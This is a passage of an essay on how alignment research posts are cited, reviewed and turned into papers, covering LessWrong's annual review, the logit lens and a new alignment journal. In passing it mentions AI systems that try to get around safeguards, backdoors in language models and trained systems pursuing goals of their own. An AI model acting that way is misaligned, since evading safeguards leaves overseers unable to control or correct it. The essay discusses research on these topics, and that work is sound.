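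Turner thanked him and predicted that the comment would improve both the post and the paper his team was preparing. That paper appeared in August 2023. In its abstract, the team wrote that past work had learned steering vectors, while their own method computed them from the difference between a pair of prompts. This claim is narrower than the post's because it presents only the way of getting the vectors as new. It is also close to Steinhardt's distinction between training and averaging. His comment may not be the only reason for the change, since preparing a paper for academic readers tends to narrow its claims anyway.

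### The refusal-direction post

A shorter dispute began in April 2024, when Andy Arditi and his colleagues posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. Andy Zou, writing through Hendrycks's account, objected that a section of his earlier paper with Hendrycks on representation engineering already showed "exactly this", and said the post should cite it. Arditi denied that the post duplicated the paper. In notes dated 29 and 30 April, he explained that Zou had added the citation request in a later edit, which Arditi hadn't seen when he first replied. He called the request "highly reasonable", said the omission was his and his colleagues' fault, and reported that they had added a related-work section citing the paper and many others.

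Arditi's team had carefully read the relevant section of the paper before writing the post, and they thought their own result was different. In Steinhardt's terms, they knew the earlier work and had something to add, but readers couldn't have learned that from the post. The team could explain this without searching for anything, and they did so within days, which suggests that it wasn't very hard.

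### Second thoughts in 2026

In April 2026, a researcher who had pushed for related-work sections on LessWrong four years earlier explained why they had stopped. They had found an unfinished draft from late 2022, which argued that the lack of citations led several people to derive the same results and made it harder to see what a post contributed.

The researcher remembered two examples from that time. Neel Nanda's well-known post on how a small network does modular arithmetic had no related-work section. Wentworth's posts on natural abstractions mentioned physics and statistics, but not the machine-learning research on similar questions.

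In 2022, the researcher had wanted related-work sections mainly to make people read earlier research, since they can't explain how their own work differs from it without knowing something about it. The researcher also wanted to recruit academics to alignment problems. Academics were ignoring a lot of good independent work, and following their customs seemed a reasonable way to get their attention.

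By 2026 the second reason was much weaker, because AI safety had become a more ordinary academic subject. The first had turned out to be mostly wrong. Authors who had to write a related-work section learned some names but rarely searched systematically for existing work. The researcher had also reviewed papers for machine-learning conferences and found that many related-work sections badly misrepresented the papers they cited, or seemed to be based only on the abstracts. Language models had since made it possible to write these sections with even less reading.

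They had also come to think that knowing a field's literature was much harder than they had assumed. There are many papers, and most researchers are right to spend most of their time on their own work. Junior researchers often know that reading matters but haven't learned how to read a paper quickly or check that they have understood it. Teaching those skills, or writing a good literature review for everyone to use, would probably help them more than another formal requirement.

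This is one person's impression, from an essay they wrote quickly, although studies of citation in other fields have also found many errors. The 2023 dispute partly supports it. Turner's team wrote a related-work section that cited 14 papers, including the closest recent one, and two experts still couldn't see what was new. Requiring a section would have changed nothing, since the team had already written one. The experts needed a better paragraph about that closest paper, in a place where they would find it.

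The researcher's main disappointment, that related-work sections don't make authors search, doesn't apply to the refusal-direction dispute, because Arditi's team had already found the paper. A norm of saying what they knew would have been enough, and that is roughly what Steinhardt asked for in 2022. One can agree with him and also accept everything in the 2026 essay.

Neither dispute involves an author who had never heard of the earlier work, one of the possibilities Steinhardt raised in 2022. Such an author can't cite the work, whatever the norm, but could still write that they hadn't looked for earlier research. That takes ten seconds, and expert readers would then know what to expect.

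### What a norm would cost

A proper search for related work may take an author a day or more if they don't know the subject well. Suppose the search and write-up take only six hours and save each well-informed reader five minutes. The post then needs 72 such readers to save as much time as it took, and many posts will never have that many. A short statement of what the author already knows might take ten minutes, which two readers would make up for if it also saved them five minutes each.

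This burden falls on the author while the benefit goes mostly to other people, which is a reason to have a norm at all. But a demanding norm could stop people from posting. Steinhardt was happy to see fewer posts, but a student with a half-formed idea and no adviser might keep it to themselves, and nobody would know the norm had deterred them.

During the 2023 argument, Raemon offered another defence of posting early. He thought of a LessWrong post as something like a submission to a journal, rather than a finished paper. On this view, a commenter who points out overlooked earlier work is doing the equivalent of peer review, and the author can then fix the post. He thought the site lacked a good way to mark work that had been through this process. Another user said more bluntly that it was silly to hold a forum to a journal's standards.

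Both disputes fit Raemon's description fairly well. Turner reorganised his references, added a paragraph and thanked his critics, and Arditi's team added a section within days. An EA Forum user reached a similar view when considering whether people should familiarize themselves with the literature before posting. Authors can state at the top how confident they are, and a commenter can link to the relevant paper later. Better still, the commenter can summarise the paper's argument and reconsider it. The user was worried about information cascades, and a writer who hasn't yet read the standard answer may at least produce an independent one.

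However, a journal finds reviewers and holds the paper back until they reply, while a LessWrong post is reviewed only if the right person happens to see it. In 2024 the uncited paper was by Zou and Hendrycks, who had good reason to point out the omission. In 2023 the most useful comment took a professor an hour, and he said people like him had mostly stopped reading. A typical post gets no comment from anyone so well placed. Even when it does, many readers will already have seen the original version, since a post gets much of its attention in its first few days.

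The criticism was also misdirected, in a way. Steinhardt had commented on Turner's post because he thought he might learn something from it, so he made demands of it that he didn't make of less promising posts. An author who saw this might conclude that including a related-work section mainly invites complaints about it.

### Does the earlier work contain the answer?

Some forum authors doubted that the academic literature had much for them to cite. The strongest version of their argument is that alignment researchers often ask what will happen with systems far more capable than today's, while most academic papers are about making current systems perform better. A careful search therefore turns up many papers that share a keyword and few that help. The 2026 essay partly agreed. Its author had found that academic work rarely contains exactly the answer a researcher wants, and that people who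 dismissed safety research as something already done in 1985 were generally wrong.

In one of Hendrycks's own comments, a claim of precedence didn't hold up very well. In a discussion of AI systems that monitor other AI systems, he quoted two sentences from an article he had co-written some years earlier. One said that monitoring systems need to be robust to adversaries, and the other that "tripwires" could expose misaligned systems early. Buck Shlegeris, whom he was replying to, didn't think either sentence was closely related to his own point, and thought the first was a version of an argument he had been criticising. A bare citation would have hidden the fact that the two texts disagreed despite using the same words.

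An author who finds only loosely related work can make their own contribution clearer by saying that the nearest paper uses a different method or answers a different question. Turner's two added sentences did this. The 2026 essay suggested that a good related-work section often explains why the existing work is bad, which is also a reply to authors who saw the sections as a way of making them share credit with academics. Academic work can also be worth reading without containing the whole answer. The research on image models didn't show how to steer GPT-2-XL, but it might have suggested what to try.

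Commenting on a paper about hidden backdoors in language models, Hendrycks also said that the safety community paid vastly more attention to a subject once a group it recognised took it up, or once someone attached a story about advanced AI. He had been recommending research on backdoors since about 2019 and had helped run competitions on them with thousands of participants. If he's right, missing citations inconvenience readers and also make it easier for the community to overlook useful research because it came from people outside the groups it recognises.

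During the refusal-direction dispute, Hendrycks agreed that people should be free to publish research updates without a full literature review, provided they don't expect citations. Arditi's team had included instructions for citing their post. Hendrycks thought that authors who ask for academic credit should also give it, because otherwise everyone would have a reason to rush out daily notes.

The rule is attractive because it lets authors choose. It's less clear how it would work for posts that become influential by accident, since hardly anyone writing a quick take expects others to build on it for years. An author who was still interested in the subject could add a comparison once the post became influential.

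Since 2022, language models have made related-work sections easier to write and earlier work easier to find. An author who has read nothing can now generate a plausible section, so including one is much weaker evidence that the author knows the field. Authors can also have a model search for earlier work, as one person replying to Steinhardt hoped to do with GPT-3, and readers can do the same when a post looks familiar. But the results don't show which earlier work the author actually used. In Arditi's case, a search would have found the paper on representation engineering, but it would not have shown that his team had read it closely and decided their own result was different.

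## How older posts are reviewed and brought back

Most posts leave LessWrong's front page within days, so a researcher who could have built on one may never see it. The site's recommendation engine recommends some older posts based on users' clicks. In several other practices, people decide which older posts deserve another look. The largest is LessWrong's annual review, which also covers the Alignment Forum, since every Forum post appears on LessWrong.

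### The annual review, step by step

LessWrong reviews posts in yearly batches, so each one is between one and two years old when its turn comes. The round for 2024 posts began on 1 December 2025 with an announcement by RobertM of the LessWrong team, whose opening question was *Are we full of bullshit?* RobertM argued that the site needs a check of this kind because most of its subjects don't allow decisive experiments. Even machine-learning results that anyone can replicate may say little about the questions behind them, such as whether AI will kill everyone. The review is a chance to see whether posts that excited people still make sense after the excitement has worn off. (The team argues every year about whether it is worth the time, and RobertM is one of the more sceptical members.)

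Users nominate a post by casting a preliminary vote for it. The usual strengths are 1 for a good post, 4 for an important one and 9 for an extremely important one. Each voter has 500 points to spend, and the prices fit the formula

cost = n(n + 1)/2,

where n is the strength of the vote. A 1 therefore costs 1 point, a 4 costs 10 and a 9 costs 45. With 500 points, a voter can afford eleven 9s, with a total strength of 99, or fifty 4s, with a total of 200. So it's expensive to insist on a few favourites. If someone overspends, the software scales all their votes down. One user complained that only very active readers would know enough posts to use up 500 points, which would give them more influence than everybody else.

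Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, during which users review them in a special kind of comment. The instructions discourage verdicts such as "this post is great" and call for specifics such as "I've linked this to ~7 people and it helped them understand X", which a pingback doesn't provide.

Posts with at least one review then go to a final vote, in which the software multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* explains that earlier rounds had given triple weight to everyone with at least 1,000 karma, and the organisers disliked the sharp cut-off. Under the new rule, most long-standing users have eight or nine times a newcomer's weight, and a few have 14 times. The new weighting is smoother, but it gives karma considerable influence over a process that is partly meant to be a check on karma.

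The moderators publish the full ranking and use it, with some editorial discretion, to choose the year's best posts. In the early years they printed these posts as books, mostly working down the ranking until they ran out of room. Since February 2024, the top 50 from each year have had a permanent page. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) describes the page's six sections, two of which are about AI.

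The 2024 round is the latest completed one. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that 671 of the year's 4,826 posts were nominated, and that 196 of those received at least one review and a positive total. The table compares this round with the previous one and the first. In the first round, 59 of the 430 eligible voters voted, according to Pace in *2018 Review*.

| Posts from | Posts written | Finalists | Reviewers | Voters |
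|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 1,500 | 75 | 39 | 59 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 209 | 100 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 196 | 94 | 363 |

The number of voters has grown since 2018 partly because the rules changed. In the first round, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Turnout is still modest, and only 135 of the 363 voters in the latest round cast six or more votes. Good reviews have sometimes earned their writers money. For the 2022 round, *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists prizes of $50 to $200 for 31 of the 227 reviews and mentions two people the organisers paid to write reviews.

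### Does hindsight agree with karma?

After the first review, users found a correlation of 0.355 between the finalists' karma and their review votes. Leaving out one post, which voters had marked down heavily because of who wrote it, raised the correlation to 0.425. Squaring these numbers suggests that karma accounts for roughly 13 to 18% of the variation in review votes. An EA Forum user found a similar correlation, 0.47, for that site's Decade Review.

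Posts' karma and review scores rose together up to about 150 karma. Above that, karma was a much weaker predictor of the review score. One user took this as weak evidence of an information cascade. Another possible cause is that every vote counted at the voter's full strength until June 2018, which could have inflated the karma of popular posts from earlier that year.

Both numbers are imperfect tests. The comparison covers only nominated posts, and including the hundreds of low-karma posts that nobody nominated would probably have made the overall correlation stronger. Many people also cast both kinds of vote, and they were more likely to have read the posts that stayed on the front page longest.

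A user commenting on RobertM's announcement proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that readers had loved but that turned out to be false or badly confused. Another user replied that subtracting the review results from the karma ranking would produce that list. Nobody seems to have published such a list for alignment posts, so there is no systematic record of which ones have gained or lost standing. The subtraction would also mix up posts that reviewers rejected with once-popular posts that they forgot, since posts that nobody nominates are never reviewed.

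The rules discourage criticism in another way. A post needs one review to reach the final vote, and even a negative one counts, so a critic who thinks the post is undeserving does better to wait until someone else has praised it. Any review also brings the post back to the front page, where its fans may see it and vote for it.

If a critical review earns at least 10 karma, the site shows an extract from it whenever it features the reviewed post. *AI Control*, about keeping AI systems safe even when they try to get around the safeguards, ranked first among the posts of 2023. John Wentworth disagreed with this whole approach, and people who skim the page of winners see his objection beside the post. This is a much better place for a disagreement than the bottom of a long comment thread, where Wentworth's withdrawal of a claim about natural abstractions remains.

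Two 2023 posts discussed earlier did well in the vote. The synthesis of natural abstractions by Chan, Lang and Jenner came 14th, although one of its co-authors doubted that it had been very useful. The post on steering GPT-2-XL came 18th, despite the argument over whether its method was new. The rankings show that voters valued both posts in hindsight, but they don't show why.

Voters in the review also favor a wider range of topics than people who link to posts. Going by their titles, just over half of the top 50 posts from 2023 were about AI, compared with nearly all of the hundred on Raemon's list of the most-linked posts of 2022. But alignment posts have done well from early on. In the *2019 Review*, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* came first among established users, followed by the introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which is about trained systems that end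 up pursuing goals of their own. In the 2024 round, Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the essays on how humans should regard AIs with different values, took first place and five other places in the top 50.

Reviews are often more informative than the ranking. In the Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)*, an author looks back on a paper whose main contribution was negative results about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Because of those results, the team gave up interpretability work a few months later. Anyone thinking of continuing the research would find this useful, and couldn't learn it from the paper's karma or pingbacks. Another reviewer called one of MIRI's published dialogues perhaps the best of the set, but was confused about how to relate to the dialogues overall because the arguments seemed so closed off.

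### Curation

Posts wait at least a year for the annual review, but LessWrong's moderators also curate about three posts a week, choosing those they consider especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important. They choose only from frontpage posts, so announcements and passing news almost never qualify. A curated post gets a star beside its title, and the latest three appear in their own section on the home page.

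The moderators also email each curated post to subscribers. According to *LessWrong FAQ*, the list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half of them opened the email. The post's title should therefore reach at least 15,000 people who might not have visited the site that week.

Curating three posts a week comes to about 156 a year, or roughly 3% of the posts written in 2024. That is about three times as many as the review honours, and a few moderators choose them instead of several hundred voters. Curation mostly gives fairly recent posts a second round of readers, and it does little for a good post from 2019 that everybody missed. Nobody has published figures on whether curated posts attract more follow-ups than similar posts the moderators passed over. Even if they do, curation may not be the reason, because moderators are presumably trying to pick posts that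 would have done well anyway.

### Newsletters, surveys and concept pages

Researchers have also written summaries that connect scattered posts and papers. Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018. He summarised selected recent research and added his own opinion, so subscribers could follow the field without reading all of it. The newsletter lapsed, and an attempt to revive it in mid-2022 didn't last long. A reader who regretted this suggested that LessWrong hire part-time staff to bring relevant outside work onto the site, so that researchers wouldn't have to follow a dozen blogs. Digests such as *AI Safety at the Frontier*, which covers papers, now partly replace the newsletter.

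A writer called Larks also published a yearly review for donors, which covered what the main AI safety organisations had produced and compared them as places to give money. The last edition covered 2021. Readers asked for more, and one offered to pay for reviews of 2022 and 2023. Another thought the reviews might be more useful than ever because the field was so much busier, though Larks's time had also become more valuable.

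When someone asked whether donors had used these reviews, Larks said that some had, occasionally years later, but that they generally didn't say how much they gave. The highlight was that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned the reviews, though Larks didn't know of anything he did as a result. So there is some evidence that the reviews influenced donations, but none about whether they led anyone to take up an old idea.

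The "Shallow review" series has partly replaced them. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, surveys the research programmes then under way. It came 46th in that year's annual review, so voters did value a summary of other people's work. A 2024 edition followed, and traders in a play-money prediction market, *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, put its chances in the next review at 24%. LessWrong's team has encouraged such markets to keep the review in people's minds all year.

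Surveys of this kind go out of date, and a new edition doesn't correct the old one. LessWrong's concept pages avoid that problem in principle, because users can keep editing them. Each page explains a term and lists posts that use it, so someone who arrives from a 2026 post can find the discussion from 2020. In 2025 the LessWrong team added the pages of Arbital, an older site that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped create to explain mathematics and AI alignment. The import put years of his explanations on the same site as the posts that rely on them.

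A concept page is only as current as its last edit, though. Writers may also link to it instead of the posts it describes, as Morgan S did in the opening of a post on prosaic alignment.

### An attempt at peer review

Summaries help readers find posts, but they rarely include a close check of the argument. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, posted on 16 February, adamShimi (2021) asked which Alignment Forum posts he and fellow researchers Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret should review in depth. They hoped to learn what makes a good review and eventually to write guidelines for an official process. The LessWrong team supported the idea, but the three were acting on their own.

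Many of the suggestions came from authors putting forward their own posts. Wentworth offered several that he was confident in and invited people to try to refute them. Another author wanted to know why readers kept asking him how quantum computing could help with alignment, when his post argued that it couldn't. Someone else suggested starting with the posts that had the most karma, because flaws in those would matter most. Another worry was that public reviews would be painful for some authors and might discourage them from writing. Shimi thought reviews should be public but agreed that authors should hear about them in advance.

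The first post they reviewed was Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Kokotajlo had asked what AI researchers could do with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times as much computing power. He started from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which gave a 50% chance that this much or less would be enough for transformative AI. If you think 80% is more realistic and otherwise keep the shape of her forecast, smaller increases also become more likely to be enough. By his calculation, this moves the median date for transformative AI to the late 2030s.

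*Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* says that the post's relevance depends on the world actually getting a trillion times more computing power fairly soon. Kokotajlo answered in the comments that the post didn't assume this and that he didn't believe it. One reviewer reread the post and conceded that he had misread "by the 10^35 mark" as "at" that mark, but he kept a version of the objection. He argued that showing you can make a thing for a trillion dollars is no reason to think you can make it for a million.

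One commenter then used an example with two fair coins to illustrate how evidence of this kind should change a forecast. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. You then see that the second coin is heads, which rules out a score of 3. If you scale up the two remaining chances in proportion, you get 67% and 33%. The right answer is 50% each, because the second coin's result doesn't change the chances for the first.

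In the same way, learning that 12 OOMs would probably be enough doesn't necessarily make it much more likely that four would be. Kokotajlo pointed out that the second coin had also ruled out half of the ways to score 1, so the ordinary rule still worked if you applied it to each case separately. He accepted that the commenter's view made a fair amount of sense, but he still thought the evidence about 12 OOMs was relevant to smaller amounts too. By then the disagreement was much narrower than the one in the review. An organiser of the annual review later agreed with Kokotajlo that the reviewers hadn't described his post fairly.

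Their second review, from 6 June, covered Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity*. Demski had proposed that an AI should learn norms from human feedback even though no piece of feedback is fully reliable, much as people learn a language without a perfect set of rules. Jérémy wrote the review for the group, summarising the post, examining whether its examples fitted its argument and considering what it added to the field.

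He objected that language was an awkward example of a task with an ideal answer, because correct usage differs between, say, journalism and fiction. He also thought that the technical last part belonged in a separate post, and that Demski hadn't shown his requirements to be critical for safety, though a later post by Demski had supplied some of the arguments. A careful journal referee might make similar comments.

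The group published these two reviews in the 110 days after the call for suggestions, a rate of six or seven a year, while the Forum was getting hundreds of posts annually. The reviewers don't seem to have said how many hours each review took or why they stopped, but three people had to read each post they reviewed closely, agree on a text, and then answer a long comment thread.

A later discussion, *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, suggests why nobody made the practice routine. One researcher wasn't excited about extending the annual review to alignment research, because forum commenters didn't seem good at engaging with details and many didn't know enough machine learning to judge a paper. Another participant said reviewers would have to be better judges than the authors, which seemed unlikely. A third saw a case for reviews but wasn't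 confident they were worth the time of senior people such as Shah and Buck Shlegeris, who had already spent a lot of time arguing about many of the top posts.

Reviewers from different schools of alignment research would also disagree about what counts as good work. A theorist's objections might not interest an experimenter, and vice versa. The 2021 reviewers partly avoided this problem by asking authors what they wanted reviewed, but an official process could hardly be limited to authors who volunteer.

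### Recognition and new research

All these practices can get an old post noticed, but it's harder to find cases in which they led to research. The annual review seems the most likely to have done so. The organisers of the 2023 round praised Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* and a long review by Steven Byrnes of the debate over the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly outgrow whatever had kept it aligned. Both pieces respond to earlier work at length rather than just praising it. The annual review may well have prompted them, although Wentworth and Byrnes both write a lot and could have written them anyway.

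Other reviews seem to have had less effect. The organiser who wrote up the 2024 results said that a review by Zack Davis had influenced their vote, but that few others had. The interpretability team had changed direction before the review was written, and the review recorded that decision for other people. Kokotajlo's exchange with his reviewers improved his argument, but most of the improvements are in the comments.

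Nobody appears to have measured whether a place in the top 50 brings a post more follow-ups. Researchers could test this by comparing posts just above and just below the cut-off, which is fairly arbitrary. An organiser once wrote that after years of thinking about it, they still had no great way to decide which posts had "won". A post in 48th place is therefore probably not much better than one in 53rd, but only the higher-ranked post gets a permanent spot on the page of winners.

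A researcher could take the ten posts just above the cutoff and the ten just below it in each of the seven completed rounds, and count later links from other authors. The 2018 to 2022 winners all joined the page in February 2024, so for those years the count should start then. Each group would have at most 70 posts, many of them not about AI, and the most recent winners have had less than a year to attract links, so only a fairly large effect would show up.

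## How posts become papers and how papers cite posts

The annual review and the concept pages mainly help people who already use LessWrong. Other researchers are more likely to come across a post in a paper's reference list. In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, about half of respondents said the Alignment Forum was the main place they shared their research. Much of that work can reach the formal literature only if papers cite the posts or authors turn them into papers.

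### The logit lens

The logit lens is a technique for looking inside a language model. The writer nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*, using OpenAI's GPT-2.

GPT-2 predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its largest version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but it represents each position in the text with a list of only 1,600 numbers. Each of the model's 48 layers changes this list in turn. A matrix, W, converts the final list into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

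Normally the model does this conversion once, after the last layer. Nostalgebraist did it after every layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W x_ℓ),

where x_ℓ is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, rescaled to a standard size. At the last layer, this gives the model's actual prediction. At earlier layers, it gives something like a draft.

The model's intermediate guesses often made sense. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess for the next token was "oreceptor", which later changed to "oregressive". By the middle layers, the final answer usually ranked near the top. Nostalgebraist was more surprised that even the earliest layers almost never looked like the input. The model seemed to turn each word into a guess about the next one immediately.

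Comments on the post soon led nostalgebraist to qualify that last finding. Nostalgebraist had measured how far each draft was from the final prediction, using a quantity that changes if you swap the two things you are comparing. Two commenters suggested measuring from the input as well. When nostalgebraist did this, the sudden jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller, and the model turned out to preserve some rare words, such as "plasma", fairly well. A long addendum to the post now reports these results.

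Nostalgebraist had opened the post by describing the observation as one "which I have not seen made elsewhere". Another commenter later found a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, that came out a few months before the post and "invents essentially the same technique". The commenter asked anyone citing the post to cite that paper too. Researchers who know only the post's main text could easily credit nostalgebraist with being first, and some papers do.

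### What a later paper corrected

In May 2021, nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models and linked to the results from the top of the post. The lens worked fairly well on every size of GPT-2 but was practically useless on GPT-Neo, where it produced very unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. A variant of the method helped a lot with some models.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) investigated this weakness. It also found the logit lens unreliable on GPT-Neo, and on BLOOM, another model. It argued that even where the method seemed to work, the output was hard to interpret, because a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers.

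Nostalgebraist had seen how this could happen. A layer could rotate the whole list of numbers without losing any information, and W would then turn the rotated list into nonsense. The 2023 paper's solution is to learn a correction for each layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ convert layer ℓ's activations into the form the last layer uses. The researchers train them so that the prediction read from each layer matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. They have to repeat this training for every model, while the original lens needs none. The paper corrected the method and showed where it fails, but nostalgebraist's finding that GPT-2 forms intermediate predictions still holds.

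Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, had complained in 2022 that forum posts rarely cite what they build on. The paper credits the forum post in its introduction and explains what the older method does and what is wrong with it. This is close to what he had asked forum authors to do.

People on the forum have kept using the logit lens too. GreaterWrong's copy of the post lists more than 70 incoming links, about a dozen of them from comments. Only three posts linked to it before the end of 2021, but eight did in the first seven months of 2026. Turner's diamond story got most of its links within eight months. People probably keep citing techniques for longer than arguments because they cite a technique whenever they use it, even if they have nothing to say about it.

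The commenter who found the BERT paper guessed that *interpreting GPT* was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature and asked whether anyone had figures, but nobody replied with any.

### How a post looks in a reference list

Such figures are hard to compile partly because papers cite posts in different ways. The tuned lens paper cites the post like any other source, as "(nostalgebraist, 2020)". A teaching chapter from Bau Lab, a university research group that studies the insides of neural networks, credits the idea to "an anonymous blog post", then gives the post's title and names LessWrong. Nostalgebraist is a pseudonym the same person has used for years, so the post isn't anonymous. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* names the forum instead of the author.

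A careful entry would give the author's name exactly as it appears on the page, the full title, the site, the date and the address. For this post, that would be:

nostalgebraist. "interpreting GPT: the logit lens." LessWrong, 2020 (edited May 2021).

The note about the edit is useful because a reader can't tell from the year 2020 alone which version the citing author meant. Someone who read the post on its first day saw no addendum and no results for GPT-Neo. On arXiv, each revision of a paper has its own version number, which an author can cite.

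An Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong at a different address, so two papers can cite the same text as if it came from two places. Software that matches references by address would count these as citations of separate works.

Publishers normally solve this problem with a DOI, a stable identifier that posts don't have. Google Scholar can list a work it has found only in other works' bibliographies, so a much-cited post may appear there. Scopus indexes selected journals, books and conference proceedings, so a post has no record of its own in the main index for citations to link to.

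Some authors also hesitate because they aren't sure a post counts as a source without formal review. Machine-learning researchers cite arXiv papers all the time, and those don't have to be reviewed either. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is a proper piece of scholarship on a suitable subject, but they don't give authors feedback. The purpose of the citation matters more than whether the post was reviewed. If an idea came from a post, the post deserves credit, however informal it is. If an author relies on a result from the post, they should check the result, as they should with a preprint.

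### Turning a post into a paper

The logit lens spread without nostalgebraist writing a formal paper about it. Other authors rewrite their posts as papers, as Turner's team did with its post on activation vectors. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a December 2017 post with no experiments, also became a paper.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what you care about once you start optimising for it. Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen and illustrated them with height and basketball. Tall people tend to be better players, but the tallest person in a group is probably not the best, because height is only part of what makes someone good. The relationship breaks down at extreme heights, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk. Practising basketball won't make you taller, because skill doesn't cause height. If a team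 selects for height, players may lie about theirs.

The first of these has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the measure U is the sum of the true value V and some independent noise X, both normally distributed around zero. If you pick something that scores u, its expected true value is

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)).

When the noise varies as much as the true value, you should expect only half of what the measure promised.

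In March 2018, David Manheim and Garrabrant put a longer treatment on arXiv, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The paper discusses economic regulation and public policy as well as AI, and an economist who would never have cited LessWrong can cite it. It has an ordinary reference list, while the post links to related ideas. According to its abstract, the paper expands on "an earlier discussion by Garrabrant", so a reader who starts with the paper can find the post.

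When a post also becomes a paper, its citations are split between the two versions. Suppose 60 papers use a taxonomy that appears in both, of which 25 cite only the post, 20 cite only the paper and 15 cite both. The post then has 40 citations and the paper has 35. Both counts are too low, and their sum, 75, is too high because it includes 15 papers twice. Finding the correct total requires comparing the two lists of citing papers, but most indexes don't have a list for the post.

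Turning a post into a preprint doesn't always get the work counted. *Mind the Gap!* draws on the proceedings of 12 conferences and leaves out arXiv, partly because preprints aren't peer reviewed and partly because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice. It would therefore exclude *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* as well as the original post.

### Is a paper worth the time?

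In 2023, a machine learning academic invoked the motto "publish or perish" to urge alignment researchers outside universities to make their work legible to existing academic communities. People he had spoken to felt they could already talk to everyone they needed to. He thought they were missing people they had never met, some of whom might have useful expertise. He thought engaging with any field, not only machine learning, would usually be worthwhile if the work could fit there.

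The most detailed reply came from a researcher who had worked on alignment full-time for two years, drawing heavily on neuroscience, without publishing a peer-reviewed paper about it. He estimated that for some people and projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would at least halve the time left for working things out and explaining them to other alignment researchers. They could lose even more useful time if aiming for a conference changed which problems they chose. He agreed that somebody should explain alignment research to the wider field, but thought that people employed by computer science departments already did this constantly.

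He also doubted that papers reach more people. Plenty of conference papers have few readers, and he thought a post without in-group jargon was about as likely to reach machine-learning researchers. He wrote that posts "take absurdly less time". Instead of papers, he wrote posts for neuroscientists and emailed the people whose work he discussed. One of them told him that he might be the first person to have read a certain paper closely, apart from the author's collaborators and the referees.

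Another researcher, who writes for both journals and forums, objected that a publication mostly benefits other people, so an author who weighs only their own costs and benefits will publish too little. He also thought that people easily convince themselves they are making progress when a referee would quickly show that the work was incomplete or that someone had already done it. He added that emailing strangers works better for someone with a PhD than for a newcomer with no track record.

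An outside reader gave forum discussions of "semiotic physics", which applies the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models, as an example of what he saw as duplication. He said the users wrote as though nobody had tried it before.

If the first reply is right that conferences can halve a researcher's output, a conference paper has to be at least twice as useful to the field as the post it replaces. A paper on a technique that thousands of people could use may well be that useful, but a paper on an argument that matters to 20 specialists who have already read it on the forum almost certainly isn't. For much of the exchange, the two sides were talking about different kinds of work, and neither had data on how often academics read posts.

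They did agree to compromise by putting the work on arXiv without peer review. The author still has to write in an academic style, but gets a citable paper within days. In 2023 this was good advice for nearly everyone. Since then, authors have gained another place to submit, and arXiv has become harder to use.

### The Alignment Journal

People had wanted a journal for alignment research for some time. In *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, adamShimi proposed one shortly before his experiment with reviewing forum posts. One commenter wasn't convinced that peer review produces deep feedback. He had published a few physics papers, and the only useful referee comment he had ever received pointed out a typo. Another commenter thought that an existing journal on artificial general intelligence set a poor precedent, but was willing to try the smaller first step of giving safety researchers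 public feedback.

The Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors on 22 October 2026, is a much larger undertaking. Its managing editors are Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who had earlier compiled the database of AI safety papers with Deibel. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, they said they wanted work that needs "a more rigorous assessment than a blog post" but is unlikely to get into a machine-learning conference, for instance because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. They are starting with foundational research, such as the theory of agents, formal safety proofs and the theory behind interpretability. Much of what people post on the Alignment Forum fits this description.

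Authors can submit a preprint at any time and in any format, according to the Alignment Journal website. The editors then look for reviewers. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* explains that manuscripts under review appear on the home page, so anyone can volunteer to review one. The journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early. Language models help by flagging checkable errors, suggesting reviewers and comparing the reviewers' comments with the paper's contents.

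For each accepted paper, a reviewer writes a short public summary of its main contribution, strengths, weaknesses and caveats, and who should read it. These summaries could help when readers can't tell what is new in a post, as happened to two experts in the dispute over Turner's activation vectors. They would have learned it from an informed outsider's summary, which they might have trusted more than the authors' own account.

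The editors chose a journal over a conference partly because a journal can publish papers without waiting for an annual deadline. They hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission, though they expect to be slower at first. They have also promised to publish their turnaround times and to keep accepted papers online even if the journal closes.

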